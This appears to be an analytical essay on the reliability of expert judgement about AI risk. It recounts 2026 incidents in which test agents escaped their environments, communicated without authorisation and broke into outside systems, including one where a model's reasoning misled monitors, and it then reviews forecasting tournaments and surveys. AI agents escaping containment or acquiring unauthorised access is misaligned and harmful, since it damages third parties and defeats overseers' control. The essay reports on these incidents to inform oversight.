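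In the summer of 2026, developers learned they had misjudged both. OpenAI had "tested and validated" its environment, while Anthropic had relied largely on an outside partner to set up the environment correctly. METR had been more wary. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that they could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents could not yet make one hard to shut down, but expected that to change substantially in the coming months.

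METR's warning was in the right direction, but it gave no probability or date, so we can't say how accurate it was. The companies could also withdraw from the exercise without public notice, and METR admits leaving out some unflattering claims that it considered weakly supported and not very relevant.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated without authorisation and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and it eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during tests. In all four, a mistake in the partner's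 set-up had left the models with internet access.

The companies took a long time to recognise what had happened.

| Failure | First sign or event | When the company understood it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, unauthorised agent activity | Late May | 20 July | About 8 weeks |
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three incidents found | April | Late July | About 3 months |
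| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | About 7 months |

OpenAI had several chances to notice sooner. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service, which the security team repaired before the tests resumed. The leaders of that response did not know about the agents' communication or did not grasp its importance. Staff treated a near miss as a technical fault, much as NASA's managers treated falling foam as a maintenance problem.

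Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI, the developer of the models behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught an AI agent in its systems but did not know whose it was. OpenAI connected the agent to its own models four days later. Anthropic began checking its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public statement. In a letter, the Office of US Rep. Casar argued that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

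Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the January incident. Staff found it in August while gathering material for an independent investigation by METR. They then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. These delays matter for judging expertise. Until July, nobody had corrected an Anthropic engineer who believed the tests were properly closed, so that belief had seemed right for months.

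Both companies then changed their procedures. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in tests or training. It expects staff who receive the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this attack. Greenblatt's investigation did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes, so it can't confirm the estimate.

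Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company paused cybersecurity tests, added a monitor that can block an agent's action before it takes effect, and asked partners to check that an environment is closed before each test. The company also admits that its earlier monitoring had neglected tests, especially those run by outsiders.

Checking the set-up before every test should give engineers the fast, clear feedback they had lacked about open connections, but it will not show whether the next model can escape through a flaw they have never seen.

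### Behaviour after release

In February, Anthropic had a reasonable argument that it could predict how Claude would behave once deployed. Faults that appeared after release had generally also appeared in testing, and earlier models had been widely used without signs of a consistent hidden goal. This gave its staff real feedback on ordinary misbehaviour but much weaker feedback on hidden misbehaviour, because a model that concealed its goals well would also have shown no signs of them. Anthropic had not tested how well its investigations after release would catch such a model.

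Anthropic now says that its testing before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in the four incidents. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether the targets were real and offered no permitted way to succeed, so staff could not learn from testing how the models would behave in the situation in which the incidents occurred.

These incidents took place in tests, with the models' cybersecurity safeguards off, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. How common it seems depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. The four incidents involved seven test runs among 481 million records, or about 1 in 69 million. The first search found six such runs in 141,000, or about 1 in 24,000. When Anthropic recreated a faulty test, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying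 incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Someone deciding whether to put that model back into a badly designed test should use an estimate close to 80%. None of the three figures is a good estimate for ordinary customers, because the records came mostly from testing and training.

The feedback was hard to interpret even with detailed records. In July, Anthropic said the incidents looked closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. After further experiments, it decided that the models had been explaining away good evidence that the targets were real, and that they were reckless in pursuing their tasks. It regretted drawing strong conclusions from what the models wrote about their own beliefs. To learn to predict a model's behaviour, experts need to understand why it acted as well as what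 it did. Anthropic's experts knew what the models had done and had their written reasoning, but still misjudged why they had acted.

### The judgement about catastrophe

No one has had feedback on whether a given system will cause an AI catastrophe. Anthropic wrote that the probabilities for the threat from automated research were difficult to assess and that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood.

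Breaking the question into steps makes it easier to discuss, but small errors in each step can compound. Suppose a catastrophe would require a model to have a harmful goal, escape its controls, avoid detection for long enough and then defeat society's attempts to stop it. If experts give each step a 10% chance, given the ones before it, the total is 1 in 10,000. If the true chance of each step is 30%, the total is 0.81%, or 81 times higher. The steps are also connected. A model clever enough to escape is probably better than average at avoiding detection, so treating the steps as independent would make the total too low.

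The failures of 2026 give some evidence about escape and detection, but hardly any about whether a model would pursue a harmful goal of its own, because investigators found that the agents were trying to pass tests. An engineer who learned a great deal from those failures would have better grounds for judging those two of the four steps, but could still be badly wrong about the overall risk.

### How long the lessons last

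One view of 2026 is that the field is finally getting the feedback it needs. Companies found that they had been wrong to trust their test environments, published much of what they learned and changed their methods. One company's disclosure prompted another to look for the same problem. In Anthropic's recreated test, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Claude Mythos 5. If developers keep recording such results, their staff could become much better at predicting whether containment will hold and how models will behave.

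The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so we don't know how they would act if they took the same surroundings to be real. Some of Anthropic's new monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would also have missed the most worrying incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the targets as not real.

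The other view is that models change too fast for old lessons to keep applying. In February, Anthropic used experience with Claude Opus 4.5 to argue how Opus 4.6 would behave. It warned that this was "not a fully general form of argument", because it worked only if the two models had similar training and capabilities and the first had shown no serious warning signs. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic had an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic had also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". OpenAI likewise cautioned that "future incidents may not resemble this one".

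The methods and standards keep changing too. In the spring, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them for flaws, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions since 24 February. At least one made only minor changes, but frequent revisions make it harder to tell whether a company has met its own standard over time.

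Each view is right about some lessons. "Check that the internet is closed" and "tell the security team what the researchers saw" don't depend on which model is running, so staff who learned them in July should still benefit from them in several years. A finding that a model behaves recklessly in 30% of runs may no longer hold after the next round of training. Containment is the most worrying case, because a more capable agent may find flaws that its predecessors missed. An environment that contained a hundred weaker agents could fail to contain the first stronger one, just when engineers were most confident in it.

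A regulator can therefore ask the developer which differences between the old model and the new one would make the old evidence irrelevant. Anthropic's own conditions of similar training, similar capability and no serious warning signs are a good start, but the company also decides whether its next model meets them. Before testing each new model, staff could write down how often they expect it to misbehave on tests already run on the previous one. Comparing these predictions with the results over several generations would show whether the company decides well. If the predictions proved accurate even after large jumps in capability, staff would have earned more trust than they would from another release without problems.

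## How forecasts about AI have scored so far

Many forecasts about AI can now be checked, and researchers have scored people's predictions of test results, company revenue and the risk levels that a developer gives its own models. None of these forecasts was about catastrophe, but the scores show which judgements have held up and which way people tend to be wrong.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

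From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next two or three years and others about 2030, 2050 or 2100. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. It wanted to know whether participants who disagreed could change each other's minds, and whether those who forecast the near future well hold different views about distant dangers.

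By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities participants gave to four AI results that occurred. Domain experts are participants who forecast within their own field.

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
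| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Four surprising results are harder to dismiss than one, which would prove little. If the results were independent, the experts' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four would happen, and the superforecasters' would imply about 1 in 32,000. The results were not independent, since the same advances raised scores on all four tests. But however closely they were linked, the chance of all four can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, which the experts put at 8.6% and the superforecasters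 at 2.3%.

Participants could not revise their forecasts after 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. This timing excuses some of their error, but a forecaster who expects to be surprised should spread probability over a wider range of outcomes.

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology and overestimated its progress, so they were not simply too cautious about new technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median domain expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and domain experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

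The domain experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better record on AI may therefore partly reflect a tendency, common among people who work on a technology, to expect it to advance quickly. To separate knowledge from enthusiasm, a reader would need to see how the same experts scored on AI milestones that were not reached.

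### Equal scores and simple rules

Superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be chance. One group gave the AI results more than twice the probability that the other did, but most of the questions were about other subjects, and a large gap on a few questions can disappear in the average.

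An overall score can hide a difference in accuracy on AI questions. If we treat the four AI results as yes-or-no questions, the experts' probabilities have an average Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82, where lower is better. If the superforecasters had scored 0.10 on the other 34 questions and the experts 0.13, both groups would have averaged about 0.18 overall. A board that chose its AI adviser by overall score would then miss the experts' better accuracy on the AI questions, which mattered for its decision.

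The institute also compared the participants with two rules that need no knowledge of the subject. One assumes that nothing will change, and the other extends the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The rules were right most of the time because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is roughly the difference between a middling participant and one who beats five-sixths of the others. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the extended trend. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Experience and skill therefore helped somewhat, but extending the trend on a graph would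 have given much of the same benefit.

That comparison covers all the subjects together. A rule that always predicts no change could not have predicted a gold medal in mathematics, so its good overall score is no reason to use it for AI. Very few AI specialists took part, so the two groups' equal scores don't show that specialist knowledge of AI is worthless. On one question about when advanced AI would arrive, the institute counted 5 domain experts and around 30 superforecasters.

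The experts who took part and stayed for months may also have thought differently from colleagues who declined. Readers who discussed the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

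### The AI Digest survey

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, began collecting forecasts for 2025 from a very different group. It recruited 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and its posts on X. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that helped analyse the results, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

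The survey participants expected AI to move fast and were asked how fast. They could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer, and about a third did.

| Question | Figure when the survey began | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome | Share of 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
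| SWE-bench Verified (real programming problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
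| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The median forecast was close to the outcome on most of the tests. Across all seven questions, about 77% of the 906 ranges contained the outcome, which is near the 80% that perfect calibration requires and far better than people usually manage with such ranges. But the ranges cover only seven outcomes, so they are much weaker evidence than 906 independent forecasts would be.

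A median can also look more accurate than the forecasts behind it. Soon after the survey began, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement had a median around 30% below the eventual result, while those made afterwards had a median around 10% above it. These errors nearly cancelled when the forecasts were pooled, which helps explain why the survey's median was within a point of the right answer.

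The outcomes used to score these forecasts are less certain than they look in a table. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the test's seven problems and one developer's model, and rival models might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers rewrote most of its tasks in July 2025. Epoch AI also corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, so the share of ranges shown may be based on the lower figure.

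Participants' written reasons suggest two causes for the mistake on Cybench. Some called the test hard and did not extrapolate from its past trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that does well at hacking contests might bring unwelcome attention. This second group was forecasting the companies' behaviour as much as the models' ability, and was wrong about the behaviour.

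Revenue surprised participants most. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure, which was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the combined revenue rate at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many participants said they expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling the corrected figure gives $19.2 billion, which is more than a third too low because revenue grew about 4.8 times. Extending the trend would have fixed the Cybench forecasts but not the revenue forecasts.

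Epoch AI thinks forecasters did worse on AI's real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. Public worry about technology, for example, has followed no regular trend, and forecasters overestimated it by a factor of three.

### Forecasting a company's risk levels

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it gives its models in four areas. The levels, which OpenAI defined in 2023, run from low to critical.

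| Area | Change asked about | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | No answer, because OpenAI removed the category |

The forecasts on the three answered questions have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% to everything. Three linked questions are far too few to judge anyone by, but there is no sign in this score of the accuracy that the same people showed on tests.

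On biological risk, many participants argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI knows of nothing that contradicts this. But a model could also reach the high level by giving people with basic training, such as a first university course in biology, meaningfully better help in creating a known kind of threat. Participants did not expect this to happen, and Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, seems to have met this standard.

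A question like this scores a forecast against a company's decision, and OpenAI sometimes raises a level as a precaution. A forecaster who said 30% may have misjudged the model's ability in biology, the company's caution, or both. The company could also abolish the scale, as the persuasion question shows.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public. Many of its questions are about 2030 or 2040, so few of the outcomes are known yet.

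One early result repeats the pattern of the tournament. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers a round that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. Panellists forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the round closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, so the 2026 figure will be at least as high as the median expert's forecast for 2030.

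The miss is real but smaller than it sounds. A reader of the institute's post noted that the section contained only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The question was also about the best score by any model, so with many models tested, one lucky run could settle it. A forecaster should have allowed for that, but 14%, or about two problems out of 15, left very little room for a lucky run.

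In September 2025, two months before this round began, the institute published its finding that forecasters underestimated AI progress. Panellists who knew of it did not adjust their forecasts enough, if at all.

The panellists' forecasts were not all equally low, however. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on the programming test by 2030, almost twice the median expert's figure. The claim that experts underestimated AI therefore describes the middle of a wide range of forecasts, and someone who relies on a single adviser needs to see that adviser's own.

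In another round, published in February 2026, the panel forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that scores people and models on questions about future events. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several systems now do about as well as the superforecasters' median. For the system from the company Cassi AI, the difference was well within what chance would produce. That does not prove the two are equally accurate, and the institute warns that the results may change as more questions are resolved. Parity also falls short of the event the panel was forecasting, which was AI beating the superforecasters.

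Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own company, complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's summary of the February forecasts left out nuances in the full report. The company argues for combining superforecasters with AI, which is reasonable and also in its commercial interest.

More results should follow. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a round in which forecasters predicted how the length of task that AI agents can complete, as measured by METR, would change in the near term. Those forecasts may be hard to score, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. If forecasters correctly predict a large jump in ability, the measurements might not be able to confirm it.

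For now, the shortage of results is the main limit on judging forecasters' calibration. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, lists this shortage among the field's chief weaknesses. It also describes how forecasts that have not yet come due have changed. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Prediction markets and models based on computing power have also shifted towards earlier dates.

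Several revisions in a row in the same direction would suggest, even before the outcome is known, that forecasters are slow to absorb new evidence. A forecaster who expects to name an earlier date next year should name it now. If forecasters use their evidence fully, their revisions should therefore be hard to predict and, over the long run, move dates later as much as earlier. One large revision after a year of startling news is compatible with that.

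### Knowing the capability and not the harm

When forecasters have been wrong so far, they have mostly underestimated how well AI would do. Biology shows why this does not mean that forecasts of harm are also too low.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when AI models would match virologists on a test. Epoch AI cites a study from that year as evidence that superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much models could help. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a trial in which access to AI models gave novices no significant help with laboratory work.

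Both findings can be right, because a model may answer a virologist's questions correctly while its user contaminates a sample, misreads an instrument or fails to notice that a step has gone wrong. The user also has to ask the right question and recognise a good answer.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose a novice needs both a sound plan and the technique to carry it out. Without AI, 40% of novices have a sound plan and 5% of those can carry it out, so 2% succeed. A model raises the share with a sound plan to 80%, which would be a huge improvement on a written test. If the model doesn't improve their technique, 4% now succeed. A forecaster who had expected no improvement in planning would have been very wrong about the capability, even though the success rate rose by only two percentage points.

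A trial can find "no significant help" even when a model does help. Using the same numbers, we would expect two successes without AI and four with it in a trial with 100 novices in each group, a difference that chance could easily produce. The result would not be statistically significant even though the model had doubled the success rate, and that doubling would matter if thousands of people tried. A minister should therefore ask what range of effects the trial could not exclude, as well as whether the result was significant.

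The laboratory trial also used models from mid-2025. Later models may be better at the practical part, for example by spotting a mistake in a photograph of the user's work. Trials take long enough that their models will usually be out of date when the results appear. The novices in the trial were not trying to hurt anyone, either. Someone could forecast the virology test results perfectly and still not know how many people would try to cause harm, how long they would persist or whether somebody would stop them, because these depend on human behaviour and policing.

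An expert who gives one probability for "AI-enabled biological attack" combines all these judgements. Forecasters have tended to underestimate what models know, so the record suggests raising that part of the estimate, but it doesn't show how much to change the rest. Forecasts collected before a laboratory trial begins would be a better guide to biologists' judgement of practical help, since they could be scored against results closer to the harm.

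### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The tournament's organisers had hoped to use near-term results to judge whose views of the distant future to trust. They divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The institute found that the correlations between accuracy and estimates of each risk were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

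On this evidence, a good forecasting record over the past three years is not a reason to prefer someone's estimate of long-run danger. Superforecasters gave AI a lower chance of causing extinction than the specialists did, but they can't settle the matter by pointing to their proven skill. Worried specialists can't settle it by pointing to the four AI results they found less surprising, either.

The finding is weaker evidence that forecasting skill is useless over long periods. Accuracy on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise tends to shrink the observed correlation. If the true correlation between skill and worry were 0.2, and only 30% of the variation in scores reflected skill, researchers could expect to see a correlation of 0.2 × √0.3, or about 0.11. With 169 people, anything within about 0.15 of zero could be chance, so a modest link would probably have gone unnoticed.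 The participants were also all fairly good forecasters compared with the public, and this narrower range of skill makes a correlation harder to detect.

An outcome can favour one camp over another only if the two gave it different probabilities, and on near-term questions people more and less worried about AI largely did not. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the most worried people made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. If worried participants give an event a 25% chance and unworried ones give it 20%, its occurrence favours the worried camp by a ratio of only 1.25. Someone who had thought the two camps equally likely to be right should then give the worried camp a 56% chance of being right.

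Karger and colleagues suspect that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will soon be able to prove them wrong. That would explain why the camps disagree only about distant events. They add that those most worried about AI overestimated how worried other participants were. But a worried specialist could argue that the danger comes from systems much more capable than any that existed in 2022, so believing in it gives no reason to expect anything unusual by 2025. The tournament's results fit both explanations.

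The AI Digest survey had the same problem. Participants who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 forecast higher test scores than the other participants did, but were no more accurate. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will transform the economy, because only one of them thinks the tests measure what matters. Higher scores on the same tests won't resolve that disagreement.

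The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, and the camps differ more on some of these. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists (roughly, AI that can match people across most intellectual work). Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If Bostrom affirms it, the result will favour the domain experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is very little evidence. Only five domain experts answered, so even from a nine-to-one result we would learn more about those five people's sense of timing than about whether specialists can judge the danger.

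## Testing estimates of catastrophe for agreement and stability

Nobody can score a forecast of an AI catastrophe yet, so anyone given an estimate of "3%" has to ask instead whether other experts agree, whether the same expert gives the same answer to a reworded question, and what evidence would change the estimate.

An estimate can pass all these tests and still be wrong, because experts who learned from the same books and colleagues can share a mistake. Language models are an extreme example. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes how researchers asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similar disempowerment. The answers centred on about 10%, but the models were probably repeating published polls of experts, so their agreement adds little evidence to those polls. Grace, Stewart and colleagues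 (2024) point out in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the average of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate, but averaging doesn't cancel out errors that people share.

Failing a test is more informative than passing one. If two experts have seen the same evidence and one says 20% while the other says 0.1%, at least one of them is using it badly. A listener has good reason not to treat either figure as precise, but doesn't know which is further from the truth or whether the truth lies between them.

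### Measuring consistency

Shanteau, whose review compared the professions, also worked with the psychologist David Weiss on how to assess judges when nobody knows the right answers. Their Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, which draws on earlier work by the statistician William Cochran, divides how much a judge's ratings differ from one case to another (discrimination) by how much they differ when the judge sees the same case again (inconsistency). The index does not measure whether the differences between cases are correct.

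Suppose three reviewers estimate the chance that each of three AI systems will cause a serious accident. A month later they rate the same systems again, mixed in with others so that the reviewers don't repeat their earlier answers from memory.

| Reviewer | System A | System B | System C | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10%, 14% | 28%, 32% | 46%, 50% | 648 | 8 | 81 |
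| Erratic | 2%, 22% | 20%, 40% | 38%, 58% | 648 | 200 | 3.2 |
| Uniform | 28%, 32% | 28%, 32% | 28%, 32% | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The steady reviewer's averages for the three systems are 12%, 30% and 48%. The variance of these averages is 324, which we double to 648 because each average comes from two ratings. Each pair of ratings has a variance of 8, so the ratio is 648 ÷ 8 = 81. The erratic reviewer has the same averages but far more variation within each pair. The uniform reviewer is as consistent as the steady one but doesn't distinguish between the systems.

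With so few cases, someone rating at random would score 3.2 or more about 18% of the time, so we can't tell from the score whether the erratic reviewer knows anything about the systems.

The index doesn't measure accuracy, so a judge who is consistently wrong can still get a high score. If the steady reviewer had swapped the ratings for systems A and C, the index would still be 81, but the reviewer would be giving the opposite advice about which system to worry about. A high score therefore shows only that a judge has some stable way of telling cases apart, though a low score is still a reason to doubt the judge.

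"AI catastrophe by 2100" is a single event, so nobody can rate it as a set of cases. An organiser could instead ask an expert for the chance of catastrophe in a dozen scenarios, such as with and without an international limit on training, and repeat some of them weeks later. For very small probabilities, the calculation should use the logarithms of the estimates. An expert who says 0.1% one month and 0.01% the next has lowered the estimate tenfold, but the variance of the raw percentages would hardly show it.

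### How far apart the experts are

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, explains that participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with fellow specialists or fellow superforecasters, then joined mixed groups and finally saw other groups' arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage, and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

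Specialists and superforecasters also disagreed about pandemics, and their disagreement grew with the size of the disaster. The median specialist gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of people by 2100, compared with the superforecasters' 4%. But when Clancy worked out the yearly risk of extinction that their forecasts implied, the specialists' figure was 140 times higher. Their estimates may be closer for the smaller disaster because people have some experience of pandemics that kill many, but none of extinction.

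A group's median can also hide wide disagreement inside the group. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey by Grace and colleagues, ran another survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* discusses a survey from the same month with the same median, and reports that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. Hanania argues that outsiders can generally trust experts who agree, but these experts can't agree on anything.

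Some of this disagreement may be about how governments will respond. One of Hanania's readers noted that an optimistic forecaster may expect governments to ban or curb AI. Two experts could agree about what unrestrained AI would do and still give very different estimates, so a listener should ask what policy each estimate assumes.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts, in three rounds, about 24 risks over the next five years. They judged that 18 of the risks had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if business continued as usual. If people took practical measures to reduce the danger, the number fell to five. These figures are not comparable with estimates of extinction, because the study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused, for example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, as much as a single severe hurricane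 can cost.

### When the two sides worked together

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The worried participants were all domain experts, recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, debated online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

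Both groups estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The institute defined this as human extinction or a collapse that kept either the world population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Extensive discussion barely narrowed the gap between the two groups. At the end, the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics', and many participants who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, three of them because policymakers and the public, they said, had started paying more attention after the release of GPT-4. The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap doesn't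 show how far apart experts usually are, and how little it narrowed is more informative.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement. The institute's research director said in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that he had seen no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement.

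The groups also did not disagree mainly about the near future. They searched for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer could be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

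The sceptics put the chance of such a finding at only about 1%, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. METR concluded in 2026 that AI agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but not yet one that was hard to shut down, which seems to fall short of such a finding.

The groups differed much more about the long run, although both thought AI would very likely outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the concerned group put the probability at 88% and the sceptics at 90%). The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

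The two sides' estimates were much closer when the institute asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, including the loss of half the population or a severe fall in well-being. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The interviewer took this to mean that the sceptics mostly expect the same dangers later. That may be partly right, but the question changed both the period and the outcomes, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the sceptics' jump from 0.12% to 30%.

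These differences seemed to come from the groups' choice of reference class. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out. This explanation fits the results well, because neither a few months of discussion nor a test result in 2030 would settle which comparison is right.

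A listener can also use a crux to check whether one expert's estimates are consistent. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and names an event with a 20% chance of happening. The person's estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

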